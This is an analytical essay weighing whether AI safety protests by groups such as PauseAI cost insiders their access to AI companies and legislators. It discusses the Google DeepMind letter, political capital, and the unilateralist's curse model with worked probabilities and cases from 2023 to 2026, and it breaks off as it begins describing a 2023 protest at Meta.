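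The timing of the 2026 calls points to a third cause, so they do not settle whether activism or access works better. But they are evidence against the strong version of the association argument. If protests had made the idea of slowing AI down disreputable, the people with the most to lose should have avoided it. They had a ready excuse to do so in the summer of 2026, a few months after someone who had posted in PauseAI's online chat allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, yet they adopted the idea under a different name. They might have adopted it sooner without the protests, but no one has cited an executive or a legislator who says so.

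The way activists protest still looks fringe. On 2 December, Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. A photograph from two days earlier shows a sign urging the company to stop doing a "really stupid idea", apparently a play on the initials of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI builds better AI. Amodei's November essay proposes a legal speed limit on the same process.

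## Losing access to AI companies and legislators

Insiders have access when powerful people tell them things early, listen to their proposals and sometimes promise to act on them. Insiders might get to examine a model before its release, or learn that a committee is about to redraft a clause. When they send a memo about a rule, the person writing the rule reads it. The promises they get are mostly voluntary, such as a company's commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities and publish the results.

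Transformer credits the inside game with several results. Researchers at the leading companies won large amounts of computing power for safety work. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency rules for AI. The British government's AI Security Institute hired experts from the companies to test new models, and advocates working within regulatory bodies got testing and transparency requirements into the EU's AI Act. President Trump later rescinded the order and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act, though nobody blames protesters for either reversal.

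Protest may affect companies and legislators differently because they depend on different people. A protest group may be able to supply votes that a legislator needs, but a protest outside a company's offices mostly causes trouble for the company, which depends on customers, investors and staff.

### Defensive staff

Much of the safety work at AI companies still depends on goodwill. Outside evaluators often get to examine a model because an employee argued for it. If protesters outside the office shout that the company is reckless, that employee may feel accused and stop talking to outsiders, and may find it harder to convince a manager that sharing information is safe. People raised this worry in 2023 about a proposed picket of OpenAI. It is plausible, since people who feel attacked often become defensive.

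However, the protesters' conduct harms insiders only if the manager holds it against the evaluators. A manager who can tell the two groups apart might instead welcome the evaluators, to have someone respectable to point to.

PauseAI US's approach gives some support to the worry about losing access. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an account of the group's April conference in Washington by a Machine Intelligence Research Institute employee who attended in a personal capacity. It reports that Elmore's talk favoured "moralizing, confrontational advocacy", and that the group does not work with AI companies because it thinks people inside them are too vulnerable to capture by the industry. The global PauseAI is less confrontational. Its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says that it wants industry to take part in discussions with citizens and politicians, and calls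 personal attacks unethical.

The activists' main reply is that campaigners should neither trust industry nor let it set the narrative. Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, made this argument to Transformer, citing climate politics, where companies such as Exxon lied about what they knew. He added that some people in AI safety still sort AI companies into good and bad, although all of them are in the same dangerous race.

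De Simone could accept that protest makes staff defensive and still hold this view. His claim implies that insiders overestimate the value of the cooperation at stake, because a company will rarely volunteer anything that slows it down much. Some critics also fear "safetywashing", where a company uses its safety team's work as cover for building ever more powerful models. The comparison with Exxon is loose, since the heads of AI companies have talked openly about the danger for years. But an executive can describe a danger honestly and still have a commercial interest in how governments respond to it, so De Simone is right that companies should not decide which criticism is acceptable.

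His argument is weaker as a reason to refuse all contact. A government tester who finds a serious flaw before release has done something useful, whatever the company's motives for allowing the test. If a blockade ended such testing, outsiders would have to rely on the company's word, which is a bigger problem the less they trust the industry.

No company appears to have said that a protest made it cooperate less on safety, and no employee has publicly described cutting off contact for that reason. The clearest reaction, OpenAI's office lockdown in 2025, was unrelated to sharing safety information. Some protesters do not seek cooperation. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that the way to pressure a company is to come every day and be annoying.

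### The letter to Google DeepMind

The best-documented case of activists pressing a company through legislators suggests that pressure need not end cooperation. In 2024 Google signed safety commitments that included being open about how it tests its most powerful models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. PauseAI UK's members emailed their MPs, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis signed by 60 parliamentarians. TIME reported that the signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. The page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now shows 63 signatories.

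According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the signatories wanted Google DeepMind to clarify its commitments on releasing models and working with government testers, and to publish a timetable for its safety reports. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that DeepMind denied breaking its commitments.

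Matilda da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, described what happened next in a footnote to their mid-2026 fundraising appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They wrote that TIME's article first established that the AI Security Institute had not seen Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, and that Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, a couple of months after the letter. Google may have intended to do so anyway. But if public embarrassment makes companies withdraw from safety work, this was an obvious occasion for Google to do so, and its cooperation increased instead.

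One critic objected that PauseAI had picked the wrong target, since Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing safety tests, and Meta and xAI were far worse. Besides causing resentment, this kind of targeting could discourage companies from making commitments. If companies that sign them get angry letters about them and companies that sign nothing are left alone, a sensible company lawyer would advise against signing. Campaigners can reduce that risk by also targeting the worst performers.

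The letter is also good evidence about legislators, because the signatures are public and news organisations with no stake in PauseAI reported them. Sixty politicians signed a document that a protest group had organised, so the group's name can't have been toxic in Westminster. They might not have signed a call for a pause, though. The letter made a very moderate demand, asking a company to keep a promise it had already made.

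### Spending political capital

The argument about losing access to legislators is that asking for a pause uses up political capital and gets little in return. Political capital means the limited willingness of politicians and their advisers to work on a cause.

In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) made the case by analogy with NIMBYs, people who oppose new building near their homes ("not in my back yard"). Britain's most effective opponent of housebuilding calls itself the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. Its campaigns in the 1940s helped create a planning system that grants permission sparingly and often with onerous conditions. Clare suggested that AI campaigners stop asking for a halt and instead ask that companies prove their models safe through independent audits and public risk reports, and compensate people who lose their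 livelihoods. A company that could not meet these conditions would not be allowed to release its model. Clare thought politicians would accept this more easily, and that it was closer to the safe progress most people worried about AI want.

The journalist Ezra Klein had already made a version of this argument in *Ezra Klein on existential risk from AI* (2023), an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He also stressed relationships with the few people in Washington who write laws, and said that proposals must be "on the shelf", where others can reach them, before a sudden opportunity to legislate arrives. On that view, losing a relationship may do no harm for years, until such an opportunity comes.

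One reader of Clare's post pointed out that campaigns against genetically modified crops and nuclear power had opposed those technologies by name and got results. Another thought housebuilders a poor comparison, since they are much less powerful than AI companies and governments don't see housebuilding as a race with China. A third noted that if nobody yet knows how to prove an advanced model safe, a law that requires proof amounts to a pause. Legislators' aides and industry lobbyists can work that out too, and an insider who has presented the law as a modest safeguard may then lose more trust than an activist who openly asked for a pause.

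A commenter who had helped to run a survey reported that an estimated 51% of the American public would support a pause on AI research and 25% would oppose it, while 70% wanted AI regulated the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines and 21% did not. Regulation was more popular, as Clare expected, but a pause still had about twice as many supporters as opponents. Judging by these figures, a legislator who backs a pause has more to fear from donors and colleagues than from voters, though the figures don't measure how much donors or colleagues would mind.

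The researcher Carl Shulman gave a fuller version of the political capital argument to 80,000 Hours in July 2024. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarized it as saying that, for any given level of public concern, people who worry about AI should look for policies that add a lot of safety without irritating everyone else much. Suppose legislators will tolerate ten units of trouble for the sake of AI safety. If outside testing uses up three units and provides four units of safety, while a six-month pause uses up nine and provides two, the pause provides less safety and leaves little room for other policies. Shulman agreed with Wiblin's summary and said that a pause would come "quite far down the list" of things he would ask of policymakers.

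He rated the benefit of an early pause so low because he thought extra time would matter more later. He expected progress to speed up enormously once AI could automate AI research, and having six months instead of two for safety work at that point could make a huge difference. Pausing years earlier might also use up the willingness to pause later, and if only the most worried companies took part, the least worried would gain ground. He thought a binding international agreement among the great powers "much more suitable".

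In a dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore said Shulman had since told her that he was objecting to unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not ask for. The transcript partly supports her. Shulman did make an exception for an international agreement, but he said only that he "might" see such a pause differently, and he was answering a question about mandatory pauses in general. His argument also gets weaker with time, because he wanted to save the pause for the stage when AI speeds up AI research, and Amodei said in September 2026 that it had begun to do so.

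Elmore also replies that a pause at any date requires people to start asking for it well beforehand, and that the idea becomes more popular as it becomes familiar. Her opponent answered that asking too early might alienate people who would have backed a pause later. Whether asking early reduces or increases political influence probably depends on who is asking. An analyst who gets one meeting a year with a committee chair uses up part of a rare opportunity by raising a hopeless proposal, while a group that recruits members by campaigning for a pause may end up with more people to write to the chair.

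In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Leicht predicted that moderate politicians would find it useful to condemn the pause, as an easy way to show that their own proposals were not hostile to technology. He was writing a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. By his account, moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the bill within hours, using phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First", and he saw no moderates offering a milder version.

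Leicht's prediction was good, but it gives insiders little reason to worry, because a senator who denounces a ban on data centres may do so to pass a law on outside testing. In his November essay, Amodei similarly rejected a pause and then proposed compulsory risk assessments. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2023 that members of the European Parliament disagreed with the "more alarmist statements" in the Future of Life Institute's pause letter but responded to it by calling for world leaders to meet about powerful AI. That letter came from scientists and executives, not from marchers, so the response shows only that legislators can reject a demand for a pause and still act on the concern behind it.

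### What PauseAI has achieved with legislators

PauseAI thinks insiders misjudge what legislators lack. Da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from a policy group and believes it. She does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and none of her constituents has ever mentioned the subject. They think she needs support from voters more than another expert.

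This picture is accurate enough about the industry. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the US government on AI in 2025. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reported another advocacy group's estimate of the companies' lobbying spending in early 2026.

The main example on the voters' side is Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green who came to PauseAI's conference in the European Parliament in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes describe what she told them in two ways. In their summary, she agreed with PauseAI but could not act without public support, which would make that support a condition of her acting. Further on, she agreed and asked for more public support, which is the sort of encouragement politicians give to many campaigners without committing themselves to anything. PauseAI told the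 story while asking readers for money, and it does not quote her directly. The anecdote is decent evidence that she was sympathetic, but not that letters from constituents would change her vote.

Eight members of the Parliament attended that conference, by PauseAI's count, and the group had announced an authorised demonstration for immediately afterwards. The demonstration evidently did not keep those eight away, but members who dislike protesters would have declined the invitation. PauseAI also says its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. In Australia, PauseAI reports that five politicians signed the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement after volunteers sent emails and one asked a question at a public meeting. The signatures can be checked, and the chapter says the exchange at the meeting is on video. The same log lists the government's new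 AI safety institute as a policy goal met, but nothing shows that the volunteers had any part in it.

One Australian volunteer said in the comments on the funding appeal that a politician's aide had claimed no constituent had ever raised AI with them. If that is common, a few letters could make a noticeable difference. But the theory that legislators act only when voters push them has exceptions. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed to the US administration's ban on the AI model Fable, which no visible public campaign had demanded. Fournes conceded that governments sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that a measure one executive imposes overnight can end just as quickly. The British letter doesn't fit the theory well either, since Browne and Kidron, its best-known signatories, sit in the House of Lords and have no constituents.

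De Simone began lobbying Congress for PauseAI US in 2024. After his first 16 offices, he wrote that many staff had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI, and that they were more receptive than one might expect. For the April 2026 conference, he arranged meetings for at least sixty people. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a protest outside the Capitol on the first day and visits to the offices of several House members and Senator Andy Kim. The author came away impressed but found the meetings hard to judge, because it is an aide's job to be polite. Congressional offices also routinely meet constituents, so getting a meeting is weak evidence of a group's standing. Few outsiders seem to have noticed the protest, so it is a poor test of whether protests reduce activists' access to legislators.

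Two days after the last of those meetings, members of both parties voiced fears about AI, some of them existential, at a House subcommittee's roundtable, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026). Nothing connects their remarks to PauseAI's visit, but they show that an aide who hears a volunteer talk about extinction may work for a lawmaker who already worries about it.

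### One legislator, two groups

Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to sponsor a bill that requires outside testing of powerful models. A policy group has briefed her, and she values the bill at 4 points on its merits. She subtracts 6 points for the trouble that sponsoring it would cause her with the industry and her own party, and she will sponsor it only if the total is above zero. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a protest group could change her decision in either direction.

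| What happens | Merits | Voters | Trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the policy group contacts her | 4 | 0 | −6 | −2 |
| Constituents from the protest group also write to support the bill, though they would prefer a pause | 4 | +3 | −6 | +1 |
| The same constituents call the bill a sell-out and insist on a pause | 4 | −1 | −6 | −3 |
| Protesters from elsewhere insult her staff, and her opponents link them to the policy group | 3 | 0 | −7 | −4 |
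| Constituents write, but nobody has briefed her | 1 | +3 | −6 | −2 |

The briefing and the letters succeed only in combination. Protest helps the policy group when it brings in the legislator's own voters and those voters will accept the bill on offer. When protesters attack the bill, the damage comes from their demand, and being more polite would not fix it. Only the insults to the legislator's staff harm the policy group through its reputation, because she or her opponents treat the policy group and the protesters as one.

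In April, PauseAI US mostly behaved like the helpful constituents. Its volunteers asked first for a treaty and for public statements on extinction risk, but they also brought a compromise, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. The group endorses this bill, which comes from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. At the office of the Texas representative Veronica Escobar, De Simone handled the policy and a visitor from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained the technology. The visitor thought this may have been the best of the meetings. At another meeting, an aide asked how PauseAI US dealt with the AI companies, and the official answer was that it didn't. The visitor then described conversations from the wider AI safety community.

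Relations with other lobbyists are worse. In a comment on the funding appeal, a user called davekasten complained that Elmore had repeatedly made personal attacks on the commenter and others, including staff of ARI, a group that works on AI policy in Congress, and that this made her organisation very hard to work with. An employee of PauseAI US replied that its top priority was to get volunteers into meetings with congressional offices, and defended telling people that it is wrong to work for AI companies. The complaint is first-hand testimony that confrontation has lost activists the cooperation of people on their own side. Nobody has produced similar testimony about a company or a legislator.

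## The unilateralist's curse

Activists who put insiders' access at risk have rarely asked them first. Some insiders object to this even when a protest does no visible damage. Their argument comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), a philosophy paper that is not about protest. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy livestock farmer who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

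### How the model works

Suppose that N people share a goal and that any of them could carry out a certain action alone. The action's true value is V, which is above zero if the action helps and below zero if it harms. Nobody knows V. Each person estimates it with some random error and acts if the estimate comes out above zero. Let F(x) be the probability that a person's error is smaller than x. Someone considering a harmful action will wrongly favour it if their error is larger than −V, which has a probability of 1 − F(−V). The action stays undone only if all N people avoid this mistake, so the probability that at least one of them acts is:

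1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a person deciding alone gets it wrong about 16% of the time. If five people can act, the chance that at least one does is about 58%, and with ten it is about 82%. The chance rises because a larger group has more chances for somebody to be badly wrong, even if nobody in it is selfish, biased or more careless than the person deciding alone. If six of the ten had to agree, the harmful action would go ahead only about 0.2% of the time.

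The same problem occurs in reverse when any one person can block an action. Suppose the action's true value is +1 and each of ten people has a veto. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action harmful, it goes ahead only about 18% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse and give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example.

| Rule for ten people | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Helpful action (+1) goes ahead |
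|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 82% | almost always |
| Six must agree | 0.2% | 99% |
| Any one can veto | almost never | 18% |

The model gives people who favour a picket a reason to trust their own judgement less if others have considered the same picket and decided against it. It does not show that the picket is a bad idea, because letting anyone take a helpful action does no harm.

### The remedies and their conditions

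Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can do this in several ways, each of which requires different conditions.

The simplest remedy is for the people concerned to share their evidence and reasons. This works if they can find each other, can safely share what they know, and end up agreeing, which they often do not.

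People who cannot confer can still adjust their own estimates. Experienced bidders at an auction do this because the winner has probably overestimated the lot's value. Someone thinking of acting alone should likewise ask what the action would be worth if their estimate were the most optimistic in the group. If the action's true value and each person's error both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for four people is to act only on an estimate above about 1, instead of above 0. The chance that at least one of the four takes an action worth −1 then falls from about 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But people have to know roughly how many others could act, and the paper expresses doubt that many people could do the calculation in practice.

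The last approach is to keep one's opinion but let the group decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more likely than others to be optimists. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote among everyone able to act, or to imagine such a vote and act only if it would probably pass. American microbiologists acted collectively in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar the next February could agree on safety guidelines. Voting requires communication, and any of these rules works fully only if everyone follows it.

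People leave out much of this when they pass the idea on. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explanation written for effective altruists, recommends deliberation and voting, but it also offers a shortcut: "simply defer to what the group is doing". Under this rule, someone would not publish the genome of a dangerous virus if nobody else had. The explanation adds that it is better to understand why the others have held back. That qualification matters a great deal for protests, because people who haven't picketed a company may simply not have thought of it, or may live too far away.

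### The 2023 picket proposal

In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, a software engineer from Portland, Oregon, who gave his name as Percy, made his first post on LessWrong. GPT-4 and Yudkowsky's articles had alarmed him, and he planned to fly to San Francisco in about two weeks and picket OpenAI's headquarters for a week. He hoped for favourable press coverage and new supporters. Most of the plan was still undecided, and he asked readers for help with his message, demands, public speaking, funding and lodging.

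Readers voted the post down to a score of −30. Some objected to protesting at all, saying it would set the two sides against each other and make OpenAI less willing to cooperate on safety. They thought quiet work with the companies was more likely to succeed. One reader argued that protests have force when the target depends on the group protesting, because people who can organise a march could also organise a strike or a boycott. This reader said OpenAI did not depend on Percy's sympathisers for anything.

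Other critics thought this particular picket would be a bad one. They said it had no policy demand, and that the organizer should at least name a day and a time, because people who came at a random hour during a week-long picket would find nobody there and go home. One resented a stranger "trying to command the political force of a web forum" to which he had contributed nothing. The most patient commenter advised starting with a small working group, then agreeing on one message and working out who had influence over OpenAI, and only then choosing a tactic. The commenter said this might take months and the tactic might be a letter-writing campaign.

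A defender of Percy replied that every mass movement starts with a few people and asked whether the critics would also tell climate campaigners to leave fossil fuel companies alone. The defender also cited the radical flank effect, in which a movement's confrontational groups affect support for its moderate ones.

The moderator who had approved Percy's first post then took a second, more concrete one out of public view, not wanting new users to coordinate poor plans on the site, especially if they ignored feedback. The moderator took the −30 as a sign that people in general did not think much of the plan, and urged Percy to be wary of the unilateralist's curse. But the moderator also called it horrific that some people would risk destroying everything for everyone, and said that wanting to stop them was very understandable.

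Other people gave Percy their reasons and voted, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Most of those reasons, however, did not depend on the curse. In the model, an action has the same value whoever carries it out, but Percy's critics objected largely to an unprepared newcomer doing it. The argument that nobody will turn up at a random hour, for example, would be just as good if Percy were the only person who could picket OpenAI.

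Davis (2020) argued in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* that a reviewer who can alone block a post that might spread harmful information is in the same position as an author who can alone publish it. Davis suspected that people sometimes cite the curse to protect a group's power, and thought that readers' votes might be an adequate check on bad posts. On LessWrong, the moderator removed the concrete plan before readers could vote on it. Percy's failure to engage with the criticism was a fair reason to lose patience, but the −30 was the readers' verdict on an earlier, vague plan.

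The veto covered only the website. PauseAI's announcement, *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023), invited people to OpenAI's offices from 1 pm on 20 May and called the event the first protest in history about AI safety. It fixed some of the faults Percy's readers had found by giving a start time, asking for an international summit on AI safety, and expressing "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's staff and their work.

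### How the curse applies to a blockade

The fullest statement of the argument against protest appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum at about the same time. Alistair Stewart, a master's student at University College London, asked why people who feared AI were not taking direct action. The options he listed ranged from pickets and strikes by AI developers to blocking roads, occupying offices, vandalising art and sabotaging computing equipment. He thought a global moratorium on AI development might be easier to win than one on new fossil fuel licences, because AI companies were fewer and perhaps less powerful than fossil fuel companies.

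A commenter warned that the protest might be a case of the unilateralist's curse. Stewart took that to mean one responsible government would pause while worse ones carried on. The commenter explained that the problem arose among the protesters. In the commenter's example, many LessWrong readers consider blockading OpenAI. Most decide against it because it could turn OpenAI's engineers against safety work, polarise the issue, spread a false picture of killer robots or make AI safety look crazy. A small minority thinks the effects would be good and goes ahead. The commenter wrote that people in that position should coordinate with a larger group, think harder and listen to the other side's arguments.

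Stewart asked whether the same applied to blockades of fossil fuel companies. The commenter thought it applied less. Experts and elites widely agree that carbon dioxide does harm, but did not agree that AI could cause extinction. There had already been so many climate protests that one more was unlikely to do serious damage or set the tone for later efforts. A clumsy climate policy also usually cuts emissions somewhat, while a clumsy AI policy might not reduce the danger at all.

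Stewart replied that people can support a moratorium without believing that AI will cause extinction, and cited a 2021 survey of 44 AI risk researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 32.5%. The survey is weak evidence of expert agreement, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom become AI risk researchers. He also said that the danger of clumsy policy was a reason to seek competent policy rather than no policy. The commenter remained unsure and leaned against direct action "currently".

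This is a much better argument than a bare mention of the curse, because the commenter names the harms and the facts that would change their mind. The remedies also apply differently to a blockade and a picket. A rule of following existing law forbids a blockade but gives no guidance on a lawful picket, since anyone may legally hold one.

### Whether the errors are independent

The figures of 82% and 0.2% hold only if the ten people's errors are independent. That is doubtful in a community whose members read the same forums and often depend on the same funding. Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, estimated that Open Philanthropy directed about 90% of the movement's funding.

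Suppose half the variation in people's errors comes from influences they all share, so any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5. For an action worth −1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Rule for ten people | Separate errors | Half shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 82% | 54% | 16% |
| Six must agree | 0.2% | 8% | 16% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, because ten similar people are less likely to include an outlier. But they weaken the remedy much more than they ease the curse. A majority vote that was wrong once in about 500 cases is now wrong once in 13. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) concerns votes among AI systems, but its mathematics also applies to human voters. It finds that when members' errors are correlated, the majority will still sometimes be wrong however large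 the committee grows, and that unanimous approval can sometimes be a warning sign.

So a score of −30 is weaker evidence than it looks if the voters leaned the same way for the same reason, and there is some sign that they did. *What just happened?*, a later critique of the AI safety community, describes a deep-rooted reluctance to challenge powerful institutions, most visible in how little the community criticised AI companies until recently. Readers who shared that reluctance would have disliked a picket of OpenAI whatever its merits. Davis commented that listening to one's peers can correct the curse, but that a bias shared by the whole community seems a different and harder problem. Activists are just as prone to shared bias, since people who join a protest group tend to have read the same alarming books.

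A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests that people can keep the benefits of a vote by forming their own views and then consulting widely before they act, with the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." If nine-tenths of a population take their opinion from one teacher, their agreement amounts to a single opinion. But people who want to prevent rash action often discourage the independent thinking that makes a vote worth holding.

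### Dissidents and existing pressure

The main post in that discussion objects more broadly that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom most of their contemporaries opposed, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this problem, using the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imaginary vote among them.

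Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember lone successes better than lone failures. They also grant that the curse may have done more good than harm when other pressures made people too obedient, and that conformity would make matters worse where those pressures remain strong. The post's author thinks these pressures are strong almost everywhere, since dissenters lose friends, funding and promotions. The author therefore concludes that opponents of an action should argue from its specific harms.

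That is good advice about lawful protest. Percy lost 30 points and a post before he had made any placards, so people on LessWrong in 2023 were already discouraging protest enough. It is worse advice about sharing the recipe for a pathogen, because naming the specific harm may help someone cause it.

### Whether a protest can be undone

Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is stronger when an action is irreversible and weaker when people can undo it. Protesters can end a picket by going home. PauseAI lists 14 early protests from May to November 2023, including two that were not officially its own. The locations included Google DeepMind, the United Nations building in New York, and Bletchley Park in England, where Britain held an international AI safety summit that November. Nobody has traced a lasting harm to any of these protests.

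The forum commenter worried about setting the tone because first impressions are harder to undo, which was a reasonable fear in May 2023. But few people notice a small picket, so Percy's plan was fairly safe for the same reason it looked futile. The later items on Stewart's list are riskier. If someone sabotages a data centre, no apology from other groups will keep the story out of future articles about AI safety.

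In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepted the model but thought that society often catches the mistakes it describes. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to find those effects. Markets, courts and politics also make use of overconfident people. He thought the curse mattered most for small chances of disaster, badly regulated areas and new technologies. A lawful demonstration is none of these. Police supervise it, reporters and opponents criticise it, and legislators are free to ignore it.

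### Who gets a vote

The number that matters is how many people have seriously considered the same action. Far more people are able to picket OpenAI, since almost anyone with a free week could do it. If they were all counted as the electorate for Percy's picket, LessWrong's readers would be a tiny and unusual part of it. Raising one's standard of evidence would also go wrong with a group that large, because the standard rises with the number of people, and even lawful protests would have stopped long ago.

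Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. A vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who disapproved of the action may never have acquired the means to take it. For example, someone who joined an AI company because she distrusts protest can hardly picket her own office, so a vote among those able to picket would leave her out. An action may also affect millions of people who cannot take it themselves, and there is a moral case for including them. If a pause is about everybody's survival, the relevant public is far larger than the AI safety community. Opinion polls on slowing AI are a poor substitute for a public vote on pickets, since someone who wants AI slowed down may still dislike pickets.

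They also suggest excluding from the vote anyone who would not accept losing it. In their example, four nations agree to be bound by a vote on altering the climate, while a fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. The same standard applies to people who ask for restraint. None of Percy's critics offered to join the picket if the vote went his way. An insider who would never help with a protest, however many colleagues favoured it, is asking for a veto. If ten organisations each have a veto, a protest that would do some good takes place less than a fifth of the time.

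### After protests became common

In 2023, the forum commenter urged caution because elites did not agree about the danger and few people had protested yet. Both have changed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the industry leaders who called for a slower pace in September 2026 even wanted governments and rivals to impose restraint. Not all of them expect extinction, so the agreement is still narrower than the one about carbon dioxide, but a marcher who asks for a slower pace no longer contradicts most of the industry's leaders.

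Protest has also spread far beyond the people who argue about the curse. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for the October 2026 walkout, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and Public Citizen. Only a few started out working on AI. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes earlier actions by outsiders, such as the climate group Sunrise Movement, which protested at Altman's house over his support for a federal bill.

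This weakens the argument in two ways. One more march can no longer introduce the public to the idea of protesting against AI. Restraint also solves the problem only if everyone who might act shows it, and a nurses' union has no reason to consult LessWrong before protesting. If PauseAI stopped protesting, there would still be protests, but with fewer people calling for a pause. The commenter's point about clumsy policy still holds, though, and the argument still applies to untried tactics such as sabotage, because organisers can't learn from marches how the public would react to it.

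### Insiders who join or fund AI companies

Sempere thinks that leaders of effective altruism apply the curse selectively. Ordinary members who want to try something risky hear about the "unilateralist curse" and the need to build consensus. Yet Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its billionaire funder, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in Anthropic. Activists complain more broadly that insiders decide for everyone, while Sempere argues that the same rule should bind leaders and ordinary members.

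In a comment on Sempere's post, Eric Neyman replied that the rule does not cover both cases. Suppose a thousand thoughtful people each have a button that would eliminate all mosquitoes. If nobody has pressed it, anyone tempted to do so should treat the others' restraint as evidence against it. Someone with the only button has no such evidence. Neyman argued that when Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, Moskovitz was perhaps the only billionaire who approached philanthropy in that way, so he was like the person with the only button. Many people, by contrast, could have started an inflammatory AI campaign and had not.

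Neyman is right about the model, but his reply supports the grant less than it seems to. In the worked example, a lone decision-maker still misjudges a harmful action 16% of the time, against 0.2% for a majority of ten. Someone who is the only person able to act avoids the curse but would still benefit from asking nine other people. And the restraint of would-be campaigners is evidence only if they had thought about campaigning, which few people had had time to do in spring 2023.

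Anthropic's early funding fits the curse better than the OpenAI grant does. Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, all donors to AI safety, invested in the company. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, had the chance to invest and declined. Several people with similar concerns thus considered the same action, and the company got its money from those who judged it most favourably. The curse also applies to founding an AI company in the hope of making it safer than its rivals. By Armstrong's criteria, these decisions call for more caution than a picket does, because he singled out future AI as a new technology that combined weak regulation with a small chance of disaster. The curse applies less to taking a job at such a company, because one more safety researcher seldom determines what it builds.

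The model assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but an investor or an employee with shares also stands to gain personally. When people's interests differ, a vote may only reflect those interests, so disclosing them is the better remedy.

Some defend the investors by arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. If that is true, Dai's refusal cost him a great deal of profit and changed very little. PauseAI can now make a similar argument that calling off its marches would change very little, since other groups would hold them anyway.

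## Message discipline: accuracy, focus and how alarming to be

Insiders who cannot stop a protest can still ask the protesters for message discipline. These requests usually mix demands for accuracy, focus and a calmer tone. Accuracy means claiming only what the evidence supports. Focus means not talking about causes other than AI. The argument about tone is mostly about whether to open with human extinction.

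A campaigner can meet two of these demands and fail the third. A placard that says many AI researchers fear human extinction is accurate and on topic, but alarming. A post in favour of building more houses may be accurate and calm, but it is off topic. Evidence about one demand also has little bearing on the others. For example, a survey finding that talk of extinction puts people off would not show that the talk is false.

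### The protest at Meta

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Elmore announced a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco on 29 September. Elmore wanted Meta to stop giving away the weights of its Llama language models, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, and Meta can't take the weights back.

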